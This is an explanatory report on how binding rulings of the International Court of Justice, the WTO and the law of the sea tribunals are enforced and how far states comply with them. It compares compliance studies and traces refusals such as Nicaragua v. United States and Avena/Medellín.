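# Do States Obey Binding International Rulings? The Record of the International Court of Justice, the WTO and the Law of the Sea Tribunals

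## What makes an international ruling binding?

International courts and tribunals decide legal disputes between states. Many of their decisions are binding, which means that a state has a legal duty to carry them out even if no one can force it to. Three systems produce such rulings. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), in The Hague, is the main court of the United Nations and can decide any question of international law that states agree to put before it. The World Trade Organization (WTO) settles disputes over the trade rules that its members have accepted. The tribunals of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982), a treaty on the use of the oceans, deal with matters such as navigation, fishing and pollution. None of these bodies commands police or soldiers, and each can hear a case against a state only if that state has consented in some form.

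### Binding force, enforceability and compliance

Whether a ruling is binding, whether it is enforceable and whether states comply with it are separate questions, though discussions of international courts often confuse them. A ruling is binding if international law obliges a state to carry it out. It is enforceable if some institution or another state has the legal power and practical means to compel or penalize a state that disobeys. Compliance is conduct that matches what the ruling requires, whatever the state's motive. It can be partial, when a government carries out only some of the orders, and it can come years late. A government that withdraws its troops because it can no longer afford them complies as fully as one that withdraws them out of respect for the judges. A high rate of compliance therefore does not by itself prove that rulings change what states do.

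Suppose two states, Norland and Sudmark, have accepted a court's jurisdiction, and the court orders Norland to withdraw its patrol boats from a bay that belongs to Sudmark. Norland now has a legal duty to leave. No institution can punish it for staying, Sudmark is too weak to pressure it, and the boats remain. The order is binding from the day the judges issue it, even though nobody can enforce it and Norland does not comply.

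### How each system gets its cases

Jurisdiction is a court's legal power to decide a case. At the ICJ it depends on consent that each state gives separately. All 193 members of the United Nations are automatically parties to the Court's Statute, the document that sets out its powers, but this alone does not allow anyone to sue them. Article 36 of the Statute provides for several forms of consent. Two states can sign a special agreement to bring a particular dispute to the Court. A state can join a treaty with a clause that sends disputes about that treaty to the Court. It can also file a general declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction over legal disputes with any other state that has accepted the same obligation, and can limit how long the declaration lasts.

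*The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma* (Garay, Hathaway and Zhang, 2025) reports that by September 2025, 74 states had general declarations in place and hundreds of treaties contained a clause that gave the Court jurisdiction. These clauses can bring a state before the Court in a case that it would never have agreed to at the time. For example, Ukraine sued Russia under the clause in the Genocide Convention two days after the invasion of February 2022. It framed the dispute as one about Russia's false allegations of genocide in eastern Ukraine.

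If a state denies that it has consented, the judges decide whether it has. A state's refusal to take part in the proceedings, known as non-appearance, does not stop the case either. Under Article 53 the Court can rule in favour of the side that did appear, but only after satisfying itself that it has jurisdiction and that the claim is sound in fact and law.

All of this concerns contentious cases, which are disputes between states that end in a judgment binding on the parties. The ICJ also gives advisory opinions, which answer legal questions from the General Assembly, the Security Council and other authorised international bodies. No state is a party to advisory proceedings.

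A government consents to the WTO's dispute settlement system once, when it becomes a member. Article 23 of the WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* requires members to use this system when they seek redress for a breach of the trade agreements, and forbids them to decide for themselves that a breach has occurred. The complaining state first asks for consultations. If these do not settle the matter within 60 days, it can request a panel, usually of three people. The members, meeting as the Dispute Settlement Body, must set up the panel no later than the second meeting that has the request on its agenda, unless they decide by consensus not to. Any member at the meeting, including the complainant, can block that consensus, so the accused state cannot keep the case from going ahead.

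The Law of the Sea Convention also makes jurisdiction compulsory for every state that joins, but with a long list of exceptions. The two sides must first exchange views on how to settle the dispute. They may agree to conciliation, in which a commission hears both sides and proposes a settlement that neither has to accept, as Tufts University explains in *LOSC Dispute Resolution Provisions*. If they do not settle, either side can start proceedings without the other's agreement. States may declare in advance which forum they prefer: the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) in Hamburg, the ICJ, or one of two forms of arbitration. If the two sides have not accepted the same forum, the case goes to an Annex VII tribunal, an arbitral tribunal set up for that dispute alone.

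The exceptions are broad enough that a government can belong to the treaty and still keep its naval operations and maritime borders away from judges. Under Article 297, a coastal state need not accept compulsory settlement of disputes over its control of fish stocks in its exclusive economic zone, the belt of sea in which it alone may exploit the resources, or over some of its decisions about foreign research there. Article 298 allows any state to opt out, by written declaration, of cases about sea boundaries and historic bays, military activities, certain kinds of law enforcement, and disputes the Security Council is already dealing with. A state that opts out of boundary cases may still have to go through conciliation. Under Article 281, as the international lawyer Bjørn Kunoy describes, the parties to a dispute can also agree to set the compulsory procedures aside. When the two sides disagree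 about whether an exception applies, the tribunal decides.

### Where the duty to comply comes from

The duty to carry out an ICJ judgment comes mainly from Article 94(1) of the United Nations Charter, in which every UN member promises to obey the Court's decision whenever it is one of the parties to a dispute. Under Articles 59 and 60 of the Court's Statute, the judgment is final, cannot be appealed, and binds only the parties and only in that case. If the ICJ orders one state to stop a practice, a neighbour that does the same thing has no duty under that judgment. A party can seek revision only if it discovers a decisive new fact within ten years of the judgment, and the Court may require it to comply with the judgment before considering the request.

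Provisional measures are interim orders that protect the parties' rights until a court decides the case. For a long time, it was unclear whether the ICJ's provisional measures were binding, because Article 41 lets the Court "indicate" measures that "ought to be taken", which a government could read as advice. The Court settled the question in 2001, when it held in the *LaGrand* case between Germany and the United States that such orders are binding.

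Article 65 of the Statute allows the Court to give advisory opinions, but nothing in the Statute obliges states to act on them. In rare cases another treaty can make an opinion binding. Garay and colleagues cite the constitution of the International Labour Organization, which does this for opinions that the organization requests. Otherwise an opinion has only indirect legal effect. The judges may state in it that a treaty or customary law already obliges states to do something, and that obligation binds them regardless of the opinion.

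The Law of the Sea Convention uses firmer language than the ICJ's Statute. Under Article 296, a decision is final and the parties to the dispute must comply with it, although here too it binds nobody else. Under Article 290, a court or tribunal may "prescribe" provisional measures to preserve the parties' rights and to prevent serious harm to the marine environment, and the parties must comply promptly. ITLOS can issue such measures even while the parties are still forming an Annex VII tribunal to hear the dispute. Article 292 adds a procedure called prompt release, for quickly freeing a detained ship and its crew against a bond. The tribunal sets the bond and decides only the question of release. Once the shipowner or the flag state posts the money, the detaining state must let the vessel go, but its courts may still try the case against the owner or the crew.

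If a WTO panel finds a breach, its report "recommends" that the losing member bring its measure into line with the trade agreements. A panel's report gains legal force when the Dispute Settlement Body adopts it. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the system that the WTO replaced in 1995, every member had to agree to adoption, so the loser could block the ruling against itself. *Arrested Norm Development* recounts that in 1988 even the European Economic Community conceded that this might seem "illogical". WTO members now adopt a report unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it. Despite the word "recommends", the parties must accept an adopted appeal report unconditionally, and Article 22 of the WTO *Understanding* ranks full implementation above both compensation and trade sanctions.

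Either party can appeal a panel report to the Appellate Body, a standing group of seven, and WTO members may not consider the report for adoption until the appeal is complete. If the Appellate Body cannot hear appeals, a losing state can therefore keep a report from ever becoming binding by appealing it.

### What can follow when a state refuses

The Charter contains one enforcement procedure for the ICJ. Under Article 94(2), if a party fails to comply with a judgment, the other party can turn to the Security Council, which "may, if it deems necessary" make recommendations or decide on measures to give effect to the judgment. Garay and colleagues write that the drafters feared an unfulfilled judgment could set off new political tensions, but the drafters deliberately left the Council free to do nothing. The duty to comply in Article 94(1) covers every "decision" of the Court, but Article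 94(2) refers only to a "judgment", so it is doubtful whether a state could use it to enforce provisional measures.

If the Council did decide on measures, they would be binding, because Article 25 obliges all UN members to carry out its decisions. Such a decision needs nine of fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. Article 27 requires a party to a dispute to abstain only from decisions under Chapter VI of the Charter, on the peaceful settlement of disputes, and under one paragraph on regional arrangements. This rule does not cover decisions to enforce ICJ judgments, which the Council takes under Article 94, in Chapter XIV. A permanent member that loses at the ICJ can therefore veto enforcement of the judgment against itself, as the United States did in 1986 after it lost to Nicaragua.

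The Council has never used this power, as Harvard Law School (2024) and Garay and colleagues both note. Garay and colleagues expect that it most likely never will, and they consider the prospect of a veto an important reason. The veto can hardly be the whole explanation, since most states have neither a veto nor a permanent member that would reliably use one for them. The Council has also made little use of the Court even when no losing state needs protection. According to the Harvard primer, it has asked the ICJ for an advisory opinion only once in more than seventy years. *In Hindsight* (2017), by Security Council Report, an organisation that follows the Council's work, likewise finds that the Council has scarcely used the Court. In *Dialogue with Legal Practitioners*, ICJ judge Julia Sebutinde describes compliance as a voluntary act of sovereign states and enforcement as a political process.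 She expects the Council to step in only when a breach is grave enough to threaten international peace.

The WTO gives the winning state a remedy that no single government can veto. If the loser has not changed its measure within a reasonable period and the two sides cannot agree on compensation, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate with trade sanctions for as long as the breach lasts. The members grant the request unless all of them object. Arbitrators can check the amount, which must equal the harm the breach causes, so the sanctions are not punitive. The WTO itself collects no fines and seizes no goods. The winner has to apply the sanctions at its own border, so a large importer can put more pressure on the loser than a small one can.

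Part XV of the Law of the Sea Convention obliges the parties to a dispute to comply with the ruling, but the Convention creates no body to enforce it and gives the winning state no right to retaliate. A state that wins a law of the sea case before the ICJ can invoke Article 94(2) of the UN Charter, which covers all of that court's judgments but not rulings by ITLOS or an Annex VII tribunal. A state that wins before one of those tribunals can still bring the dispute to the Security Council as a possible danger to peace, but any UN member may do that with any such dispute, with or without a ruling.

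Garay and colleagues propose another way to fill the gap at the ICJ. They argue that the Charter's ban on settling disputes by force makes sense only if a peaceful alternative works, and that a state that defies the Court damages that alternative for everyone. In their view, the state therefore owes its duty to comply to all states, even though the judgment binds only the parties. Every state may then respond with countermeasures, which are acts that would normally be unlawful but that international law permits in answer to a breach. This is a new legal argument, not an established rule. The objections they address include a conflict with the Charter's text, which assigns enforcement to the Security Council, and the imbalance of power between states. A coalition of states could put heavy pressure on a small country that ignored a judgment, but would find it much harder to do the same to a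 permanent member of the Council.

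## How often do states carry out the ICJ's final judgments?

States rarely refuse openly to carry out an ICJ judgment, even though there is almost no enforcement. Most researchers who have traced what losing states did afterwards conclude that those states usually did most of what the Court ordered. Figures for full compliance range from below 40 percent to above 90 percent because researchers choose different cases and define compliance differently.

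No institution keeps an official record of whether states comply with the Court's judgments. The Court publishes its proceedings in detail up to the day of the judgment, but "it is not at all easy to find out what happened afterwards", as Judge Robert Jennings complained. Paulson (2004), in *Compliance With Final Judgments of the International Court of Justice Since 1987*, quotes this remark and relies on newspapers, diplomatic letters and other public sources. Where he found little information and no public complaint, he assumed that the state had complied. This assumption probably raises his compliance figures somewhat, though a winning state with a real grievance has good reason to complain.

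### What the studies counted

The broadest study is Constanze Schulte's book *Compliance with Decisions of the International Court of Justice* (2004), which covers 1946 to 2003. Llamzon's *Jurisdiction and Compliance in Recent Decisions of the International Court of Justice* (2007) reports that Schulte counted 27 distinct cases with a judgment on the merits, meaning the substance of the claim and not just the Court's jurisdiction. Schulte left out judgments that required no action.

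Schulte judged the record "generally satisfactory". In a passage quoted by Garay and colleagues, she names four cases in which a state openly and willfully disregarded a judgment: *Corfu Channel* (Albania), *Fisheries Jurisdiction* (Iceland), the *Tehran hostages* case (Iran) and *Nicaragua* (the United States). Four cases out of 27 would be 15 percent. Even in those four, she thought late or partial compliance, or legal or political changes, had limited the damage. She found insufficient evidence of non-compliance with any judgment after *Nicaragua* (1986).

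Paulson looked only at the years after *Nicaragua*. He listed 14 final judgments but excluded *Avena* from his analysis because the Court had decided it only in March 2004. He defined compliance as accepting the judgment as final and performing any binding obligation reasonably and in good faith. By this test he found no direct defiance, but five of the 13 judgments had met with less compliance than the others. That leaves eight, or 62 percent, with full compliance.

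Llamzon re-examined Paulson's five weaker cases a few years later. He did not calculate a compliance rate. He treated non-compliance as a matter of degree and used the word "defiance" only for a state that rejects a judgment as invalid and refuses to carry it out. He gave little weight to angry speeches if the government later did what the Court had ordered. On that basis, he concluded that almost all of the Court's decisions had achieved "substantial, albeit imperfect, compliance", and that no state had openly defied a final judgment since *Nicaragua*.

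Jones's *Why Comply?*, finished in December 2010 and published in 2012, gives the most favourable figure. It grades each of 18 judgments since *Nicaragua* twice, once for the state's first reaction and once for the eventual outcome. Libya and Nigeria both move from "no" to "yes" between the two grades. For the eventual outcome, Jones counts compliance in 17 of the 18 cases, or 94 percent. The exception is *Avena*, in which the Court told the United States to review the convictions and sentences of Mexican prisoners whom it had not informed of their consular rights.

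Jones's rate is high largely because she defines non-compliance as a "complete, unceasing refutation of the judgment". A government that accepts a judgment in words but does too little to carry it out can still count as compliant. She also marks two of the 17 successes as hard to ascertain because the judgments were ambiguous. Counting those two as failures would lower her rate to 83 percent.

*Compliance with ICJ/PCIJ Decisions on Territorial, River, and Maritime Issues* (Mitchell and Hensel, 2007) covers 29 decisions on land, rivers and sea areas made between 1923 and May 2007 by the ICJ and its interwar predecessor, the Permanent Court of International Justice. Compliance meant that both sides accepted and carried out the decision. The parties complied with 25 decisions without further litigation and with three more after one side had gone back to the Court. The only failure concerned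 the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros dams, a joint project of Hungary and Slovakia on the Danube. For the ICJ alone, the parties eventually complied with 22 of 23 decisions. Democracy made no visible difference, since the parties complied in all nine disputes between two non-democracies and the one failure involved two democracies.

This list leaves out most of the famous refusals. The *Tehran hostages* and *Nicaragua* cases did not concern territory, and Mitchell and Hensel exclude *Corfu Channel* as a dispute over compensation. Their result therefore provides a good deal of evidence about disputes over borders and fishing grounds, but very little about cases in which a court orders a government to stop using force or release hostages.

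Judge Joan Donoghue said in 2014, as Garay and colleagues report, that states had complied with "perhaps three-fourths" of the Court's judgments, depending on how one categorises some of them. In 2018 Abdulqawi Yusuf, then the Court's president, called compliance "nearly total", though sometimes late.

In *Patience and Perseverance*, the international lawyer Webb made a more recent count, covering 20 final judgments from the decade to mid-2024. She found full compliance with five, partial compliance with four and no compliance with four, while another five imposed no obligation. The count is rough, because these figures add up to only 18 and she names just three of the four cases of non-compliance. Of the 13 judgments she counted that did impose obligations, states complied fully with five (38 percent) and at least partly with nine (69 percent).

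Some of Webb's grades are generous. Uganda owed the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million in five annual instalments, and she counts it as fully compliant based on the first payment. Her evidence that Cambodia and Thailand accepted a 2013 judgment about the temple of Preah Vihear is a news article dated 2011, before the judgment was issued.

### Why the same case gets different grades

Researchers judge Paulson's five weaker cases very differently. Jones counts all five as successes in the end. Mitchell and Hensel list four of them and count three as successes.

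| Judgment | Subject | Jones | Mitchell and Hensel |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Salvador/Honduras (1992) | Land border, islands and a shared gulf | Complied, but hard to ascertain | Complied after a further case |
| Libya/Chad (1994) | The Aouzou Strip | Complied after initial refusal | Complied |
| Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros (1997) | Dams on the Danube | Complied, but hard to ascertain | Did not comply |
| LaGrand (2001) | Consular rights of German prisoners in the United States | Complied | Outside their subject |
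| Cameroon v. Nigeria (2002) | The Bakassi Peninsula and the border near Lake Chad | Complied after initial refusal | Complied |

In the Libyan case, the Court awarded Chad a border region that Libya had occupied since 1973, and the last Libyan troops left within four months. Schulte called the case "exemplary". Paulson doubted that Libya had complied fully, because later reports said that Libyans had stayed in the area and that Libya was supporting rebels there. Any judgment of Libya's compliance depends partly on how much one trusts those reports, and partly on whether a duty to hand over territory includes a duty not to support rebels in it.

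Scholars also disagree about whether to count judgments that require no action. These include judgments that reject a claim and declaratory judgments, which state what the law is or that a state has broken it without ordering any action. In *Elettronica Sicula* (1989) the United States lost its claim against Italy, and in *Oil Platforms* (2003) Iran lost its claim against the United States. Schulte and Jones leave both cases out, while Paulson includes them in his 13 cases and counts them among his eight successes. Without them, his success rate drops from 62 to 55 percent.

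Llamzon summarises a survey by Judge Shigeru Oda of the Court's cases up to 1999. Oda thought that states would comply only if they had genuinely agreed to go to court, so he looked at 13 judgments in cases where the respondent had objected to the Court's jurisdiction. He credited only seven with a meaningful result, including *Corfu Channel*, which Schulte lists as a case of open disregard. Llamzon's own review did not support Oda's theory, finding that how a case reached the Court was a poor predictor of compliance.

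Even when a judgment clearly requires something, researchers can disagree about what. The Court's orders come at the end of the judgment, in the operative part. Kuc (2024), in *Obligation to Comply with ICJ Decisions*, argues that the duty to comply also covers reasoning that directly concerns the dispute, since judges sometimes put essential details such as maps and coordinates in the reasoning. A state can usually choose how to comply, and if the order is vague, it can also choose an interpretation that suits it. In 2022 the Court told Colombia to "immediately cease" several kinds of interference in Nicaragua's exclusive economic zone. A Colombian representative reportedly replied that the judges had never told the navy to leave. Webb counts this as partial compliance.

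Kuc's main example is *Jurisdictional Immunities* (2012), in which the Court held that Italy had to ensure that Italian court decisions awarding damages against Germany for Nazi war crimes ceased to have effect. Parliament passed a law to bar such claims. In 2014, however, the Italian Constitutional Court declared the ICJ's ruling incompatible with the victims' right of access to justice, and a court in Rome later ordered enforcement against German property. Germany sued Italy again in April 2022, and the Italian government set up a compensation fund for the victims the next day. Because international law treats Italy as a single state whatever its organs do, a researcher has to give it one grade that covers both parliament's attempt to comply and the Constitutional Court's obstruction.

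Compliance is even harder to judge when the Court orders states to negotiate. In the Danube case, the Court held that a 1977 treaty to build the dams was still valid, although Hungary had abandoned the project, and told Hungary and Slovakia to negotiate in good faith about how to carry it out. The talks broke down in 1998, and Slovakia asked the Court for an additional judgment. Negotiations then resumed and continued for years without a settlement, and Slovakia withdrew its request in 2017. Both states arguably complied if their duty was only to negotiate, but neither did if they had to reach an agreement. Mitchell and Hensel recorded a failure because more than five years had passed. Webb allowed much less time in *Certain Iranian Assets*, in which the Court left Iran and the United States to agree on compensation in March 2023. She recorded no compliance because she had found no reports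 of talks by October of that year.

Researchers have no common deadline for treating late compliance as non-compliance. Paulson found that even fully implemented judgments took more than two and a half years on average to carry out. A study that ends soon after a judgment will therefore count some states as non-compliant that later comply. Webb proposes asking whether a delay was "undue", a test that human rights bodies apply to criminal trials. They consider how complex the case is, how the accused and the authorities behaved, and how much harm the delay did. She acknowledges that the analogy is imperfect, because in disputes between states delay often harms the winner. The test would at least distinguish a difficult transfer of territory from a payment that a government could make in a week.

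A state may also do what a judgment requires for unrelated reasons. The Court ruled in 2011 that Greece had broken an agreement by objecting to Macedonia's admission to NATO. Webb credits Greece with complying in February 2019, when it ratified Macedonia's membership. By then the two governments had settled the dispute over Macedonia's name that had caused the objection. Iceland ignored the 1974 judgments against its extended fishing zone, but the law of the sea soon changed in its favour and the dispute disappeared. Schulte lists the case as open disregard, while Mitchell and Hensel list it as compliance. All of the counts cover only disputes that reached a judgment, and those disputes may not be typical.

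### A hard case: whaling in the Antarctic

*Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014) raises several of these problems. Members of the international whaling convention have suspended commercial whaling, but the convention still allows governments to issue permits to kill whales for scientific research. Japan used this exception for a large Antarctic programme called JARPA II. Australia sued, and the Court held that the programme's design did not justify the number of whales Japan was killing. It ordered Japan to revoke the existing permits and to issue no more under JARPA II. In its reasoning, the Court added that it expected Japan to take the judgment into account before granting any future research permits.

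Japan cancelled JARPA II and killed no whales in the Antarctic the following season. Its ships returned in the 2015–16 season under a new research programme with a smaller quota. In 2019 Japan ended its Antarctic hunt, left the International Whaling Commission (which administers the convention) and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

Japan complied fully and quickly with the wording of the order. Under Jones's definition, this would also be full compliance, because Japan never rejected the judgment. If the Court's reasoning also counts, as in Kuc's approach, the grade depends on whether the new programme answered the Court's scientific criticisms. If it was the old programme under another name, Japan followed the order's wording but evaded its purpose, which is partial compliance at best. Webb records no compliance, citing the new Antarctic programme and a similar one that Japan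 proposed for the North Pacific in 2017. This seems too harsh, because Japan did stop the programme that the Court had condemned.

Paulson reports that most of the judgments he studied had received full compliance, "including resolution of the underlying dispute". Japan fell short of that standard at least until 2019, when it ended its Antarctic hunt. It did so as part of a decision to leave the treaty body and hunt commercially at home, neither of which the Court had ordered. A researcher could reasonably have recorded full compliance in 2014, partial compliance in 2016, and in 2019 the end of the dispute for reasons that had little to do with the judgment.

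### Has compliance declined?

Garay and colleagues argue that the older studies' favourable picture of compliance is out of date. They write that, considering provisional measures and long-term trends, "it is clear that compliance with the Court's decisions has declined". They use "decisions" for both final judgments and provisional measures, but their evidence for the two is very different.

Their evidence of a trend in compliance with final judgments is a comparison by Paulson. He estimated that states had fully complied with 80 percent of the decisions from 1946 to 1987, but with only 60 percent of those from 1987 to 2004. He wrote only that compliance "appears to have decreased". The 60 percent figure matches his count of eight successes in 13 cases, so reclassifying a single case would move it by almost eight percentage points. The drop could also be due to chance. If the chance of full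 compliance had stayed at 80 percent for every judgment, 13 judgments would still produce eight or fewer successes about one time in ten.

The comparison also favours the older judgments, because states had had at least 17 years to comply with them by the time Paulson wrote. A 1987 survey still listed *Corfu Channel* as a failure, for example, but the parties settled it in the 1990s. States had less time to comply in some of Paulson's later cases. The Court decided *Cameroon v. Nigeria* in October 2002, and Nigeria agreed to withdraw from the Bakassi Peninsula in June 2006, two years after his article appeared. Counting that case as a success raises the rate for the later period from 62 to 69 percent. El Salvador and Honduras also finished marking their border in 2006, and counting their case as a success too raises the rate to 77 percent, which almost eliminates the decline. If one instead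 keeps Paulson's original grades for his 13 cases and adds *Avena* as a failure, the rate falls to 57 percent.

Webb's count for the decade to 2024 is weak evidence of a further fall in compliance. States complied fully with 38 percent of the judgments that required something of them, compared with 55 percent in Paulson's cases. Counting judgments that required nothing as successes, as Paulson did, narrows the gap to 56 percent for Webb and 62 percent for Paulson. Both comparisons rest on fewer than 20 cases each, and some of Webb's were very recent when she graded them.

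Kenya's behaviour is harder to explain away. In 2021 it rejected the Court's ruling on its sea boundary with Somalia and maintained its original claim. Llamzon and Jones had earlier found no lasting open defiance of a final judgment since *Nicaragua*. Kenya's refusal may be the start of a trend, but a single case is weak evidence of one.

The recent examples that Garay and colleagues describe all concern interim orders, including those against Myanmar over the Rohingya, Russia over the invasion of Ukraine, Israel over Gaza and, in a footnote, Azerbaijan. Schulte had already found in 2004 that compliance with interim orders was much weaker than compliance with final judgments, so a growing number of interim orders can lower the overall compliance rate even if states treat final judgments as before.

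Garay and colleagues also give two reasons to expect worse compliance with final judgments. States now sue over human rights treaties on behalf of all the treaty's parties, even if they have suffered no injury themselves, and the governments they sue are more likely to reject the result. Weaker states are also bringing more cases, and often have little leverage over a stronger opponent after winning. Both arguments are plausible, but they are predictions. When the article appeared, the Court had not yet given a final judgment on the merits in any of the disputes over Myanmar, Ukraine or Gaza that Garay and colleagues use to illustrate the decline.

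## What happened when states refused a final ruling outright?

Enforcement has rarely made a state reverse its outright refusal of a binding ruling. Most of these disputes ended years later, after a bargain, a change in the law or a change of government, usually on terms the judges had not set. Two refusals remain unresolved: China's rejection of the 2016 South China Sea award, and Myanmar's announcement in November 2026 that it will not carry out everything the ICJ ordered after finding the country responsible for genocide.

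### Three early refusals

In October 1946, mines in the Corfu Channel, off the Albanian coast, badly damaged two British destroyers and killed more than 40 sailors. The ICJ held Albania responsible in 1949 and set compensation at about £844,000, then about $2.4 million. Albania refused to pay. Britain had some leverage because it controlled, with France and the United States, a stock of gold that German forces had looted during the war, part of which Albania claimed. Britain blocked the release of Albania's share for four decades. In 1992, after the fall of communism, Albania agreed to pay $2 million, though inflation had by then wiped out most of the debt's value, and Britain agreed to release the gold.

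Iceland extended its fishing limit from 12 to 50 nautical miles in 1972, and Britain and West Germany sued. Iceland did not appear before the Court. In July 1974 the Court held, by ten votes to four, that Iceland could not unilaterally exclude British and West German boats, and told the parties to negotiate. Iceland instead extended its limit to 200 miles the following year. After months of collisions between Icelandic patrol boats and British frigates, Britain accepted most of Iceland's terms in June 1976, and claimed its own 200-mile fishing zone from 1977.

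Iran's refusal was the shortest. Militants seized the American embassy in Tehran on 4 November 1979, and the Iranian government endorsed the seizure. The Court ordered the release of the hostages in an interim order that December and again in its judgment of 24 May 1980, both times unanimously. Iran took no part in the case and held 52 hostages until 20 January 1981. Algeria brokered the deal that freed them, in which the United States unfroze Iranian assets and agreed to drop its case. Iran therefore never paid the reparation the Court had said it owed.

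In two of the disputes, Britain and the United States each held something that the losing state wanted back. In the third, Britain had only its navy to use against Iceland, which could threaten to close a NATO base. The state with the better bargaining position largely got its way in all three, whether or not it had won in court.

### Nicaragua v. United States

In the early 1980s the United States armed and financed the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government. In early 1984 the CIA also mined Nicaraguan harbours. On 6 April 1984 the United States notified the United Nations that its general acceptance of the ICJ's jurisdiction would no longer cover disputes with Central American states. Nicaragua sued three days later. In its 1946 declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction, the United States had promised six months' notice before any termination, and the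 Court later held it to that promise.

In an interim order on 10 May 1984, the Court unanimously told the United States to stop restricting access to Nicaragua's ports, in particular by laying mines. It also said, by fourteen votes to one, that military and paramilitary activities should not endanger Nicaragua's sovereignty. American officials said the mining had already stopped, and it did not resume, but American support for the Contras continued.

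The United States had grounds to contest the Court's jurisdiction. Nicaragua had accepted the jurisdiction of the interwar court in 1929 but had apparently never completed the ratification, so the United States argued that its acceptance was invalid. The Court rejected this argument by eleven votes to five on 26 November 1984. It also found, by fourteen to two, that it had jurisdiction under a 1956 treaty of friendship between the two countries. The United States announced on 18 January 1985 that it would take no further part in the case. On 7 October it gave notice that it was ending its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction, with effect from April 1986, but neither step could stop a case already under way.

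The International Court of Justice delivered its judgment on 27 June 1986, according to its communiqué on *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986). By twelve votes to three, the judges rejected the United States' defence that it was helping El Salvador and other neighbours of Nicaragua to defend themselves. They found that the United States had broken international law by arming and training the Contras, attacking Nicaraguan ports and oil installations, and laying mines. The same majority ordered it to stop at once and to make reparation, in an amount the Court would set later if the two sides could not agree.

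Nicaragua then turned to the Security Council. On 31 July 1986 the United States vetoed a draft resolution calling for compliance, with eleven members in favour and Britain, France and Thailand abstaining. Nicaragua returned in October, this time invoking Article 94 of the Charter. Meanwhile, on 18 October, President Reagan signed legislation giving the Contras $100 million in new aid. In the Council debate, the United States argued that nothing in the Charter could "create consent to jurisdiction where none exists". The new draft urgently called for "full and immediate compliance" and asked the Secretary-General to report on progress, but contained no sanctions. The United States vetoed it on 28 October, with the same division of votes as in July.

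No state has a veto in the General Assembly, but its resolutions on such matters are not binding. The UN General Assembly's *Judgment of the International Court of Justice of 27 June 1986* (1986), adopted on 3 November by 94 votes to 3 with 47 abstentions, repeated the call for compliance. Only Israel and El Salvador voted with the United States. A year later the Assembly answered the American argument in a further resolution, recalling that under the Court's Statute the judges themselves settle disputes over their jurisdiction.

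Nicaragua had asked for at least $370 million and began a separate phase of the case to establish the full amount. In February 1990 the Sandinistas lost an election to Violeta Chamorro, whose government wanted American aid and debt relief. By several accounts Washington pressed it to abandon the claim. On 12 September 1991 Nicaragua told the Court that it was giving up any further right of action, and two weeks later the Court removed the case from its list. The United States never paid compensation under the judgment.

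#### Did the judgment change anything?

Those who think the Nicaragua judgment failed can point to the events around it. The House of Representatives approved $100 million for the Contras two days before the judgment, and the Senate did so in August 1986, seven weeks after it. If the ruling had weighed heavily with American politicians, one would expect to see the effect in the Senate vote. The war wound down for reasons that had little to do with the ruling: the Iran-Contra scandal, a peace plan that five Central American presidents signed in August 1987, and the election of 1990. Meanwhile, the United States had withdrawn its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction, which it has never restored.

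Others argue that the judgment made U.S. support for the Contras harder to sustain. Paul Reichler, one of Nicaragua's lawyers, says the case strengthened the Contras' opponents in Congress. The House rejected a request for further military aid in February 1988 by only eight votes, so even a small influence could have decided the outcome. But the Iran-Contra scandal and the Central American peace plan, which were both more prominent in the debate, could have decided it just as easily. The diplomatic damage is easier to see. The United States had to cast two vetoes in public, and close allies that normally supported it in the Security Council abstained.

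Nicaragua's withdrawal of its damages claim is the best evidence that the ruling had some effect, because a government that considered a judgment worthless would have had little reason to care whether the winner kept pursuing its claim. Nicaragua apparently got something in return, though far less than it had asked for. On this evidence, the judgment gave Nicaragua modest bargaining power and an argument to use in Washington, but it did not stop the conduct the Court had condemned.

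The American exit also did less damage to the Court than one might have feared, because smaller states did not follow the great powers out. Llamzon reports that by 2005 Britain was the only permanent member of the Security Council with a general declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction in force, but 66 of 191 states had one. By September 2025, 74 of 193 did.

### Avena and Medellín: when the president wanted to comply

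The United States failed to carry out another judgment two decades later, although this time the president tried to. The Vienna Convention on Consular Relations requires the police to tell arrested foreigners that they may contact their consulate. Mexico sued in January 2003 over more than fifty of its nationals on death row in American states whom the police had not told in time. On 31 March 2004, in *Avena*, the Court found violations in 51 cases. By fourteen votes to one, it ordered the United States to review and reconsider the convictions and sentences by means of its own choosing, but it did not annul any conviction.

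Oklahoma's governor acted quickly, commuting the death sentence of one of the Mexicans, Osbaldo Torres, to life imprisonment in May 2004 and citing the judgment among his reasons. On 28 February 2005 President George W. Bush issued a memorandum stating that the United States would comply by having state courts give effect to the decision. A week later his administration withdrew from the protocol that had given the ICJ jurisdiction over such disputes, to prevent similar judgments in the future.

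Texas refused to reopen its cases. José Ernesto Medellín, who had been sentenced to death there for murdering two teenage girls, took his case to the Supreme Court, which decided *Medellín v. Texas* on 25 March 2008. All nine justices accepted that *Avena* created an obligation under international law, but the Court held, by six votes to three, that state courts did not have to follow it.

The majority's argument rests on the distinction between self-executing treaties, which take effect in American courts by themselves, and treaties that require Congress to pass a law first. Under Article 94 of the Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the ICJ's decisions. The majority read these words as a promise that the political branches would act in future, not as a command to judges. It noted that the second half of the Article provides for recourse to the Security Council, where the United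 States has a veto, and reasoned that this would make little sense if every ICJ judgment automatically bound American courts. The majority also held that the president could not turn a treaty that was not self-executing into domestic law by memorandum, because making law is the task of Congress.

Congress could have solved the problem with a short statute, but bills introduced in 2008 and 2011 did not pass. Mexico went back to the ICJ and requested an interpretation of the original judgment. On 16 July 2008 the Court voted seven to five to order the United States to take all necessary measures to prevent the execution of Medellín and four others while it considered the request. Texas executed Medellín on 5 August. In January 2009 the Court turned down Mexico's request, but it found unanimously that the execution had breached the July order and reaffirmed that *Avena* remained binding. By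 the end of 2018, Texas had executed five more of the Mexicans in the case.

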